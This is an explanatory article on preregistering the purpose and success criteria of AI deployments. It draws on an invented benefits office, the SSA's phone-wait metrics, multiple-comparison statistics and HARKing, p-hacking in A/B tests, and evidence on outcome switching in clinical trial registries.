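# Preregistering the Purpose of AI Deployments

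## What does it mean to preregister the purpose of an AI deployment?

Preregistering the purpose of an AI deployment means writing down, before the system goes into use, what it is for and what result will count as success, and storing that text in a dated record that nobody can secretly change. Deployment means putting an AI system to work in a real setting, such as a hospital or a tax office, rather than building or testing it. The idea comes from research, where scientists register their hypotheses and methods before they run a study, and especially from medicine, where sponsors enter clinical trials in public registries. The practice is still rare among organisations that deploy AI.

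Suppose a benefits office takes a long time to decide claims. It buys an AI assistant that reads incoming claims and drafts summaries for caseworkers, and its managers announce that claimants will get their decisions sooner. A year later the waits are just as long, but the caseworkers like the assistant because the summaries are useful and the work is less tedious. The managers cite a staff survey, call the project a success and renew the contract.

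The office bought the assistant to help claimants, but once it knew that their waits had not changed, it judged the assistant by the caseworkers' satisfaction instead. Nobody lied, and that satisfaction may be worth the money, but this is still goal redefinition, which means judging a deployment by a purpose or criterion adopted after results began to appear. An office may have good reasons to change its goal midway. The change is an amendment rather than goal redefinition if the office makes it openly, gives a date and a reason, and leaves the old version visible.

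The office in the example is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the company that built and sold the assistant is the provider. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page that sets out the Act's definitions, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and "performance" as a system's ability to achieve that purpose. If the company sold the assistant as a tool for summarising claims and the summaries are good, the system performs well in the Act's sense even if every claimant waits as long as before. The office therefore can't rely on the provider's documents to state its own purpose.

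### Four things to fix in advance

A deployer can commit itself to four things before launch: the purpose, the measure, the threshold and the method of analysis.

The purpose is the problem the deployment should solve and the people it should solve it for. The benefits office might state its purpose as giving people who claim benefits a decision sooner, which rules out staff comfort as the main reason for the project. To judge whether the project has worked, the office also needs a success criterion, which consists of a named measure, a threshold, a comparison and a date. It could promise that the typical wait between a complete claim and a decision will fall by at least a stated percentage within a year of launch, compared with the year before launch.

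Choosing the measure can be harder than it looks, as the phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) shows. The agency, which pays pensions and disability benefits, runs the line on a platform with an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions. An audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), gives three different figures for waits in September 2025. The agency's headline measure, the "average speed of answer", was 7 minutes, but it counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited no time. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who took a callback waited about an hour for it. None of these averages include the roughly 25 million calls over the year that ended without any service.

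The auditors found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The agency's strategic plan had also named average speed of answer as the figure to bring down, so it did not switch goals in that respect. But an agency that had promised only "shorter waits" could have reported whichever of the three figures it liked. The metrics on the agency's public website did change during the year, under five successive commissioners and acting commissioners. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the current one told lawmakers that the agency had changed its wait-time metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling. That may well be a good reason, but an outsider can't easily tell it from a convenient one without a record made beforehand.

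The threshold specifies how much change is enough. If the benefits office names a measure but no threshold, it can claim an improvement after shortening a wait of many months by a single day. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which proposes checks that an AI system must pass before release, argues that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias, because the threshold then depends on the results it should judge. Setting the threshold also involves a trade-off, since a strict one blocks safe systems and a lax one lets risky systems through. The paper therefore includes a preregistered protocol for testing such checks, though it reports no results.

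The method of analysis specifies which cases count, over what period, and, most importantly, what the deployment is compared with. This comparator is usually the way the work was done before. At the SSA, the 7-minute figure for September 2025 is a modest improvement on the 12 minutes of a year earlier and a much larger one on the 42 minutes of November 2023. The method must also separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. From July 2025 the agency moved about 1,000 field-office employees a day onto the phone line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Anyone who wanted to credit the chatbot would have to explain how they had adjusted for the extra staff.

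The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) gives an invented example similar to the benefits office. A department awards grants for investments that cut greenhouse gas emissions, and an AI system flags possible fraud for grant officers to check. The purpose is to reject more of the applications that deserve rejection. Since nobody can directly observe whether a rejection was correct, the evaluators choose two measures: the share of applications that officers reject, and the share of rejections that applicants overturn on appeal. They randomly assign officers to work with or without the system. In the invented results, each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10% and the others reject 5%, while appeals succeed equally often in both groups. The evaluators infer that the system has increased correct rejections.

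That inference depends heavily on appeals, because the figures don't show when an eligible applicant gives up after a wrongful refusal. The evaluators also settle the purpose, the measures and the method, but no one sets a threshold for how large a rise in rejections would justify keeping the system.

### What the usual paperwork fixes

Before launching a new system, most organisations already write a business case and a press release, and the provider supplies documentation on the model. These documents usually fix the purpose and little else. A business case may forecast a saving, but this does not commit anyone to calling the project a failure if the saving never comes.

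Interviews with local council staff in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the public sector, suggest how an office can end up in the same position as the example without acting in bad faith. Many of the staff reported time saved, better work-life balance and better service. They could not translate these benefits into a return on investment, partly because the savings were in hours rather than money that a council could cut from a budget, and partly because the sector has no standard metrics for the effects of AI. Councils bought tools because they were anxious to keep up with the trend, and gave little thought to signals such as complaints and appeals. When a council has collected no other evidence, the most readily available evidence is the opinion of its staff.

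Documentation from the provider does not supply the missing information. The City of San José notes in a guide for public-sector assessors that many vendors describe their systems with technical metrics such as accuracy, whereas agencies often need other criteria as well. The right threshold can also depend on the intended use, which only the deployer knows. For example, a translation tool may have to write at a third-grade reading level for emergency messages, while an eighth-grade level is enough for ordinary public communications.

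Australia's AI standard for government agencies goes further. *Statement 12* requires agencies to select suitable metrics, and it separates measures of value, such as social outcomes or productivity, from measures of technical performance. It also recommends using several complementary metrics, since a single one can give false confidence. This is sound advice for running a system, but an unranked list of metrics would give the benefits office the same freedom it used. An agency can keep the list and still name the one measure by which it will judge the deployment.

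In *Scenario 2*, a model case in the Australian guidance, a team agrees with business leaders on improvements in processing time, accuracy and workload before it starts developing a tool to sort correspondence. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI-Ready* (2024), a guide for US health and human services agencies, grades proposals by traffic light. To get a green light for "success and failure", an agency must define both, plan how to measure them, and set breakpoints at which it will decide whether to stop or continue.

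Criteria like these become a preregistration only once the agency deposits them somewhere it cannot alter them. *BMMS* (2026), a paper on measuring whether language models comply with policies, is unusually strict about this. The researchers fixed some predictions in their code before the corresponding runs, but they declined to call this a registration because no third party could verify that the record had stayed unaltered. By the same standard, a file on the benefits office's shared drive is a plan rather than a preregistration, even if the people who wrote it are honest.

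The group behind China's national identity system for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, is one of the few deployers to have announced its questions before launch. The system ties each agent to a verified person or company without revealing that identity to the businesses the agent deals with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), released ahead of a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, lists what the group intends to report afterwards, including the hardest part of signing users up, the amount of misuse, and how many times the authorities used the tracing mechanism. The group also committed not to present a low number of tracing requests as vindication, since low adoption would produce the same figure. But it set no thresholds that would oblige it to say the system had failed. It also set no schedule, government rules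 may keep some of the figures secret, and the plan is registered only in the timestamped preprint itself.

### Neighbouring exercises

Three other exercises resemble preregistration but serve different purposes. The first, a risk assessment, deals with what could go wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations in its playbook to start with the most significant risks, define acceptable limits on a system's performance and write down which risks they will not measure. The benefits office could do all this well, and run an assistant that leaks no data and treats claimants fairly, without shortening waits. Risk assessment and preregistration do overlap. The playbook also covers tests of whether a system is fit for purpose, and it recommends recording the metrics that an organisation considered but did not use, which would be useful in a preregistration too. If the office had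 recorded before launch that it considered staff satisfaction secondary, its managers could hardly have made it the main measure of success a year later.

A benchmark test measures what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks. The assistant might summarise claims flawlessly without shortening waits, because the real delay lies with doctors who are slow to send medical reports. Data from live use do not automatically solve this problem, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using the example of self-driving cars. Companies testing such cars in California had to report each "disengagement", when the car leaves automated mode. People then used the counts to compare companies, although the companies drove on different roads under different conditions. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator starts from the claim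 to be evaluated and works back to the evidence and comparator it requires. The evaluator has to do this before launch, because some information can't be recovered later. For example, if the benefits office never logged the date each claim was complete, it has no earlier waits to compare with.

Finally, a legal limit on use defines what is allowed. For example, a rule might forbid the assistant from refusing a claim without a human decision. The office can always follow that rule and still not achieve the purpose of the deployment.

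### Who would use the record

Auditors are the most obvious readers of a deposited statement of purpose. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for outside assessors, among them which criteria define success and why the team chose to measure it that way. A year after launch, people with a stake in the project would answer from memory, and the statement would let the assessor check their answers. Legislators are in a similar position. Senator Warren requested an audit partly to learn how the SSA calculated its figures. Buyers would also benefit, because another city considering the same assistant could look up what the first city had hoped for and what it got.

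Preregistering a deployment's purpose can also help the people it affects. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, about twice as many as the year before. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, object that such a count doesn't show whether anyone gets help faster. In their view, a system that cuts off eligible people has failed, even if it catches more fraud. Preregistration cannot guarantee that an agency will share this view. The benefits office could register cost-cutting as its purpose, meet its criterion and leave claimants worse off. But claimants would at least know the purpose in advance and have time to object.

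### Why the question is open

There is little direct evidence on whether such statements stop organisations from judging AI deployments by goals chosen after the results are in. Medicine has decades of registered trials that researchers can compare with the published results. In AI, even research venues did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued for a mandate. More recent proposals mostly concern testers and developers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a check on whether an evaluation's builders registered its design beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, recommends registering the decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy. Neither proposal would bind the benefits office. On deployments themselves, the British government noted in December 2024 that few impact evaluations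 of AI existed.

It is also uncertain how far the medical model applies to AI deployments. A clinical trial usually tests a defined treatment on a defined condition. Older AI tools were similar, since each did a single task with a fixed criterion of success. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that general-purpose AI is different because most of what people now ask of it has no agreed standard of success, and findings from one setting are weak evidence about another. A benefits office whose staff use the same chatbot for letters, translations and case notes may have no single purpose to register.

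## Why does it matter whether the criterion was chosen before or after the results?

The caseworkers in the benefits office would have given the same answers to the staff survey whether their managers had made satisfaction the criterion of success before launch or a year later. The timing still matters because a choice made after the results can go wrong in two ways.

One problem is false success, in which the assistant changes nothing but one of the many measures the office tracks improves by chance. The other is substitution, in which a real improvement takes the place of the goal that was missed. This is how the benefits office redefined its goal. If the caseworkers really are happier, no statistical test will reveal a fault in the survey. Statisticians have standard corrections for false success but none for substitution, because statistics can't determine which gains are worth having.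 A registered purpose bears on both problems.

### How often chance produces a success

Suppose an AI tool has no effect, and its deployer tests it on ten independent measures. The deployer declares an improvement on a measure if chance alone would produce such a result at most 5% of the time. The probability of finding no improvement is 0.95 for a single measure and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for all ten. The chance of at least one "success" is therefore about 40%. If the deployer had named one measure in advance, the chance would have been 5%.

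How much this undermines reported successes depends on how many deployments work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 deployments truly improve the measure they were meant to improve, and the tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a real improvement four times out of five. If every deployer fixes its measure in advance, deployers will report success for 300 × 0.80 = 240 working tools and 700 × 0.05 = 35 useless ones, so 87% of the 275 reported successes are genuine.

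If each deployer can instead pick any of ten measures, and a working tool improves only one of them, then 40% of the 700 useless tools, or 281, will show an apparent improvement by chance. The test still detects the real improvement in 240 of the working tools. It misses the improvement in the other 60, but each of those deployers has a 1 − 0.95⁹ chance, about 37%, of a fluke on at least one of the other nine measures, which adds another 22 apparent successes.

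| Out of 1,000 deployments | One measure fixed in advance | Any of ten measures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported for the 300 tools that work | 240 | 262 |
| Successes reported for the 700 that do not | 35 | 281 |
| All reported successes | 275 | 543 |
| Share that come from working tools | 87% | 48% |

Even the 48% is generous, because it includes 22 deployers whose tools work but who cite the wrong evidence for them. Without them the share is 44%. Someone who knew only that 30% of deployments work would learn a lot from a success on a measure chosen in advance, but rather little from a success on at least one of ten measures.

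In practice the measures usually move together, which lowers the risk of a false success. If all ten were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single measure and the risk would stay at 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the risk is about 25%, and the share of successes that are genuine rises to a little under 60%. But a deployer may have far more than ten options, because it can split each measure by region, type of claim or month.

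The assumption that 30% of deployments work is a guess, but it is close to an estimate from A/B testing, where a company shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of a web page. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that about 70% of the effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform were truly null. Between 18% and 25% of the results that passed the 5% threshold were false, compared with 13% in the fixed-measure case above. AI deployments may succeed more or less often than changes to web pages.

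A deployer can correct for multiple measures after the fact. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of measures. With ten measures, each has to pass at 0.5%, which keeps the overall risk of a false success just under 5%. But the stricter threshold also reduces the power to detect a real improvement, from 80% to roughly 50% in this example. The correction also only works if the reader knows how many measures the deployer looked at. A deployer that names one measure in advance keeps the full power of its test, and readers don't have to trust its count of measures.

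### Choosing without noticing

Psychologists use the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. Coming up with a new idea after seeing the data is an ordinary part of research, but hiding when the idea arose is a fault. *The Costs of HARKing* compares HARKing to a Texan who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends that he is a good shot.

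In that paper Rubin distinguishes between constructing a hypothesis after the results, retrieving one from the published literature, and suppressing the original hypothesis. Suppression is the closest match to substitution. Rubin considers suppression acceptable only if the suppressed hypothesis was poorly tested and is irrelevant to the conclusions. The benefits office would meet neither condition, since it had measured its waits for a year and had bought the assistant to shorten them.

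An analyst can produce a false success without realizing it, although both terms suggest awareness. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. Preregistration fixes φ before anyone sees y. In "fishing", the analyst tries many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), is more common. Here the analyst runs only one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

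"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one sensible test and can honestly deny having searched the data for a result.

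The same thing can happen in the benefits office even if the managers stick to waiting times. Suppose the typical wait hasn't changed, but waits for disability claims have fallen. The managers find this plausible because those files are the longest, so summaries should help with them most. If waits had fallen for housing claims instead, they would have reasoned that a machine summarises simple files best. Gelman and Loken, citing Humphreys and colleagues, also describe a more sophisticated version of the mistake. A researcher with several reasonable measures infers that the one showing an effect is probably the least noisy, which may be true, and then relies on that one alone.

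Gelman and Loken say that this problem would matter much less with large real differences, large samples and accurate measurement than with small effects and noisy data. If the assistant had halved the waits on a hundred thousand claims, almost any reasonable analysis would have shown it. They also don't object to refining a hypothesis in light of the data. In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman adds that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution.

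### The argument from severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing offers an explanation of why the timing affects the evidence. On her account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing on any one measure, it has a 40% chance of passing on at least one of ten independent measures. An improvement on a measure picked from the ten after the results is therefore weaker evidence than the same improvement on a measure fixed beforehand, because a useless tool is more likely to give the deployer something to report.

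Mayo's *Preregistration, promises and pitfalls, continued v2* (2024) describes calls for preregistration, "where they matter", as calls for severe testing. Mayo includes the qualification because repeated searching can be harmless. Someone who finds their keys after searching several rooms has no reason to doubt that they found them, because searching more rooms doesn't make them more likely to mistake something else for their keys. Mayo also accepts that an analyst can sometimes compensate for a search by adjusting the error probabilities, as the Bonferroni correction does.

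Not all statisticians agree that the procedure matters. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence lies entirely in the data observed, so what the investigator planned or might have done is irrelevant. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), also from Mayo's blog, quotes a 1963 paper by Edwards and colleagues, who held that a set of observations means the same whether the researcher had planned that number from the start or stopped on seeing a result they liked. The post counters with a remark by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, himself a Bayesian, that someone who ignores the sampling plan can always reject a hypothesis, even a true one. Even if the likelihood principle is right, it doesn't help a deployer that reports one measure and omits nine others, because those nine are data too.

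In *new paper benefits of preregistration*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and his co-authors (2024) describe preregistration mainly as a tool that lets others evaluate how severe a test was. They would reserve the term for the two strictest levels of a scale used by the reviewing platform Peer Community In, at which the data don't exist yet or the researchers can't access them. By that standard, an office that writes down its criterion six months after launch, with early figures already on its dashboard, has not preregistered it.

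The severity argument, as its proponents state it, covers only false success. In an earlier post, Lakens (2019) limits preregistration to questions in which researchers estimate something about a population from a sample, because selective reporting can bias the estimate only in those cases. In a case of substitution, the estimate may be accurate. One can still extend the idea to substitution. If no result would have led the managers to call the assistant a failure, an outsider learns very little when they call it a success, however good their survey was. But this extended argument is about holding people to their word and does not rest on error rates.

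A registration needs more detail to prevent false success than to expose substitution. An article in the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* notes that when the aim is to control false positives, "the details are everything", and any departure from the plan makes the resulting probabilities wrong. Exposing substitution takes much less detail. One dated sentence saying that the assistant is meant to shorten waits would be enough to show that the managers turned to staff satisfaction later. But that sentence would do little to prevent false success, because the office could still choose between the mean and the median wait, or leave out the claims that were waiting for a doctor's report.

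### Is preregistration redundant?

The best-known objection comes from psychology. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject two claims made for preregistration. The strong claim is that it makes statistical tests more informative by solving problems such as multiple comparisons. They answer that a test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, so solving statistical problems achieves little when that link is weak. They also see little reason to believe the weak claim, that preregistration nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. An early version of the paper was titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". Two of its authors, Donkin and Szollosi, later wrote in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that they had meant only that one can't tell good science from bad by whether it was preregistered.

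The objection also applies to AI deployments. The benefits office might register an exact target for waiting times without explaining why summaries should shorten them. If the waits stay the same, it won't know whether the summaries were poor or caseworkers were never the bottleneck. Even if the waits fall, it can't tell whether another office could expect the same result.

Some of the replies accept that preregistration can't supply a theory but say it was never meant to. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* claims the more modest benefit that preregistration reduces flexibility researchers would otherwise not notice, and so gives a better idea of how uncertain a finding is. *The Objective of Preregistration* argues that critics such as Szollosi and colleagues are attacking one justification that ties preregistration to strictly confirmatory research, rather than the practice itself.

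Choosing the criterion before the results may matter even more when theory is weak. A post on Gelman's blog, *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), quotes a writer who says that psychologists have no theory of how their interventions will turn out, so they can only try them and see. Gelman replies that fields with strong theories, such as atomic physics, need statistics too. But a deployer that can't predict what a tool will do depends almost entirely on the results, so it is more important that nobody has picked them selectively.

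BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, gives the most relevant reply for deployers. It suggests that the case for preregistration may be stronger for evaluations of public policy, because these test whether a programme is achieving its intended objectives rather than whether a scientific theory is true. The benefits office likewise needs to know whether claimants are getting decisions sooner, and it can find that out without a theory of how caseworkers read. BETA still takes the objection seriously as a reminder that its programmes are only as good as the theories behind them.

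Szollosi and colleagues are more convincing when they argue against the idea that preregistration guarantees good results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They expected fewer positive results among the preregistered studies, as would happen if registration filtered out false successes, but did not find this. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that preregistration makes data harder to massage but does not change researchers' incentives. Medical researchers also sometimes switch outcomes after registering them.

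Preregistration may also be a poor fit for work that changes as it goes along, as many AI deployments do. *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel at which Miriah Meyer argued that preregistration could harm design work, which proceeds by repeated revision. The paper concedes that the value of preregistration for such work is unclear. It also calls a preregistration "a plan, not a prison", since researchers may amend it openly. It does recommend preregistering tests of how well a finished system performs, which are closer to a test of whether an assistant has shortened waits.

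### Do organisations fool themselves about their own products?

A company that tests its own website has good reason to want accurate results, since it loses money if it adopts a change that doesn't work. Even so, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found signs that some apparent successes in such tests were false. The paper studied 2,101 experiments, all started in April 2014, from 916 customer accounts on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. A dashboard showed customers every day how confident they could be that a new page beat the old one, and they could stop the test at any time. Stopping as soon as the confidence level looks good has much the same effect as choosing among measures after seeing the results, because every look at the dashboard is another chance for a fluke. Statisticians call both practices p-hacking, after the p-value,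 the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

The researchers compared experiments just below and just above 90% confidence. Which side of the line an experiment falls on within such a narrow band is practically random, so if experimenters suddenly become more likely to stop once they cross it, they must be reacting to the number. Berman and colleagues estimated that 57% of the experimenters whose tests came close to the line stopped for this reason, and that the practice raised the share of false results among their apparent successes from 33% to 42%. In the abstract of a later version, the estimates are 73% of experimenters and a rise from 33% to 40%. A company that believes a false success may also stop looking for something better, and the researchers estimated the average loss at 1.95% of the outcome the company was trying to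 raise.

The study examined when customers stopped their experiments, but not whether they switched measures. The average experiment tracked 4.67 goals, and the researchers did not know which was the main one, so they used the platform's default, "engagement", which records whether a visitor clicked anywhere on the page.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. The researchers tried fifteen widths for the band around the line, with two statistical models. At 90% confidence, they found a jump in stopping at nine of the widths, using a lenient 10% significance standard, but never with both models at the same width. They published all these estimates and argued that the simpler model suits narrow bands and the more flexible one wide bands. A reader of Gelman's blog was unconvinced, and the resulting post is titled *study of p hacking optional stopping seems p hacked* (2019).

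Miller and Hosanagar (2025) later reached a different conclusion in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, which analysed 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. If firms had often stopped experiments as soon as a result passed a threshold, the results should have piled up just past it. The paper found essentially no sign of this, either on the measure each firm had named as its target or across more than 16,000 p-values on all measures. Miller and Hosanagar's 2020 working paper, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation*, used a slightly larger sample and estimated that the main test would have detected p-hacking 76% of the time if firms had meant to p-hack a fifth of their experiments, but only about 20% of the time if they had meant to p-hack a tenth. The practice can't have been very common on this platform, but some firms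 may have engaged in it.

The working paper offers several possible reasons for the disagreement. Optimizely had a free tier for at least part of the period, while every firm on the other platform paid a monthly fee and may have taken its tests more seriously. Most of those paying firms were also trying to increase purchases, where a false success does more harm than a mistaken belief about clicks. Their platform also had a feature that resembles preregistration. Before each test, a firm could choose a target from eight measures, with purchase rate as the default, and a dashboard badge marked that target during the test. Nobody has tested whether the badge made a difference.

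The managers of the benefits office have weaker incentives to be careful than an online shop does, because they have no sales to lose if they are wrong about the assistant. They may resemble the outside agencies and employees that Berman and colleagues worry about, who benefit from reporting good results whether or not the results are real.

Both studies infer behaviour from the pattern of p-values, so neither measures substitution directly. The pattern can't show whether a firm whose sales stayed flat kept its new page anyway because visitors spent longer on it. Finding that out requires comparing what the owners of individual projects promised with what they later claimed.

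## What has registration achieved in medicine, and where does it leak?

Medical researchers have often used public trial registries to compare what the owners of a project promised with what they later claimed. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review, dates the start of two major registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry, to 2000.

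### How a trial registry works

Suppose a company wants to test a new drug for high blood pressure. Before it enrols the first patient, it fills in a standard form on a registry. The World Health Organization's minimum list of items for the form includes the condition, the treatment, who can take part, the number of participants and the outcomes. The company has to name a primary outcome, the main measure it will use to judge the drug, such as the fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks. It also lists key secondary outcomes, which might include side effects or quality of life.

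The registry dates the entry and gives it a number. The company can still edit the entry, but the older versions stay public, so anyone can see what the primary outcome was on the day the trial began. When the results come out, a reader can use the number to find the entry and check the paper against it. The CONSORT guidelines, a reporting standard that hundreds of journals endorse, allow researchers to amend an outcome after the trial starts if their paper declares the change and gives the reason. Presenting a different primary outcome without saying so is called outcome switching. The last step is to post the results on the registry, so that a disappointing trial leaves a public record even if no journal publishes it.

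Journals are one of two sources of pressure on researchers to do all this. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication. For trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register before enrolling anyone (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). They had until 13 September to register older trials. Registration then became the norm, and thousands of journals now say they follow the rule.

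The other lever is a 2007 US law that requires sponsors of certain trials to report their results, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science website that tracks compliance, the law effectively came into force only for trials due to report after January 2018. Both levers carry a penalty in principle, since an editor can refuse a paper and the US government can fine a sponsor.

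### Do results change when researchers have to register?

Some of the most striking evidence comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. It includes only trials costing more than $500,000 a year, because researchers publish most trials of that size whatever the result. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

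Registration may have caused the fall by preventing investigators from picking their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the paper reports, investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If they had been free to make that the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have passed as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

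However, much else changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish a cause. They do rule out some alternatives. The later trials did not face tougher comparators, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies also still supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But Kaplan and Irvin concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for new treatments to improve. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

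Differences in the outcomes measured could explain some of the decline in successes, but not all of it. In the paper's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones used stand-ins for health, such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, and only 4 of the later ones did. A drug can usually change such measures more easily than it can prevent deaths. But successes also fell among the trials that counted illness or death, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

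The list also shows a weakness in the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of their investigators probably registered them partway through. Registering late could still have bound them if they had not yet seen any results, but the editors' rule is stricter. Very large trials in general also tend not to show a significant benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That is 28%, about halfway between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures.

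Dechartres and colleagues avoided the comparison between decades by looking at trials of the same treatment for the same condition. They took 67 meta-analyses, which pool the results of similar trials, and in 32 of them could compare trials registered on time with those registered late or not at all. The late and unregistered trials tended to report larger benefits. Their odds ratios, where a lower number means a greater benefit, were on average 0.81 times those of the trials registered on time. The 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.02) includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

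*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found the same pattern among trials of exercise after knee replacement. The trials registered in advance also had a lower risk of bias and reported dropouts more often. Careful researchers may be more likely both to register on time and to avoid exaggerated results, in which case the pattern would be due to their care rather than to registration.

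Some journals go further and accept a study before its results exist. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the researchers find, provided they follow the plan. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared such reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, which they found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

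The two groups may differ in other ways, for instance if researchers choose the format for riskier ideas or to repeat findings they doubt. But the gap is notable because van den Akker and colleagues, who left registered reports out of their study, found no such drop. Maziarz points out that ordinary preregistration doesn't change researchers' incentives. A registered report removes one of the main reasons to want a positive result, because the journal has promised to publish the paper whatever the result. That may explain much of the difference, though nobody has separated the effect of the journal's promise from that of the early peer review that comes with it.

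### How often do papers depart from the registry?

The most detailed audit is *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), by a team based mainly at Oxford. The team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They looked up the outcomes the researchers had specified before each trial began, using the protocol if it was public and otherwise the archived versions of the registry entry. They then searched the paper for every outcome. If the researchers had declared a change, the team counted it as correct.

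Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. This figure covers much more than outcome switching as defined above. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes but only 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome. The problem is therefore smaller for primary outcomes than the 87% suggests, though nearly one trial in five is still a lot for journals of this standing.

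The researchers in one trial had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years. They objected that the team exaggerated the problem by counting each measurement as a separate outcome. The team answered, in a companion paper by Goldacre and colleagues, that the researchers had not specified any of those time points before the trial began. The choice of time point can matter a great deal when an effect fades, because researchers could report the month in which the treatment looked best.

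The 2023 review pooled 89 articles covering about 7,000 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. Results varied so widely between articles that a new one could plausibly find a rate for primary outcomes anywhere from 10% to 68%. Publication year did not explain the variation, so the review gives no sign that researchers have improved.

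These rates also include some innocent cases. Most of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed their changes, and many did not separate trials registered on time from those registered late. The review therefore could not isolate undisclosed departures from a plan made in advance, which it was meant to measure.

One example in the review closely resembles the benefits office. Researchers testing focused ultrasound on the brain as a treatment for tremor had registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome and the improvement in tremor as a secondary one. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the improvement in hand tremor after three months. Both outcomes are worth knowing, but the switch changed the paper's main question from whether the treatment was safe to whether it worked.

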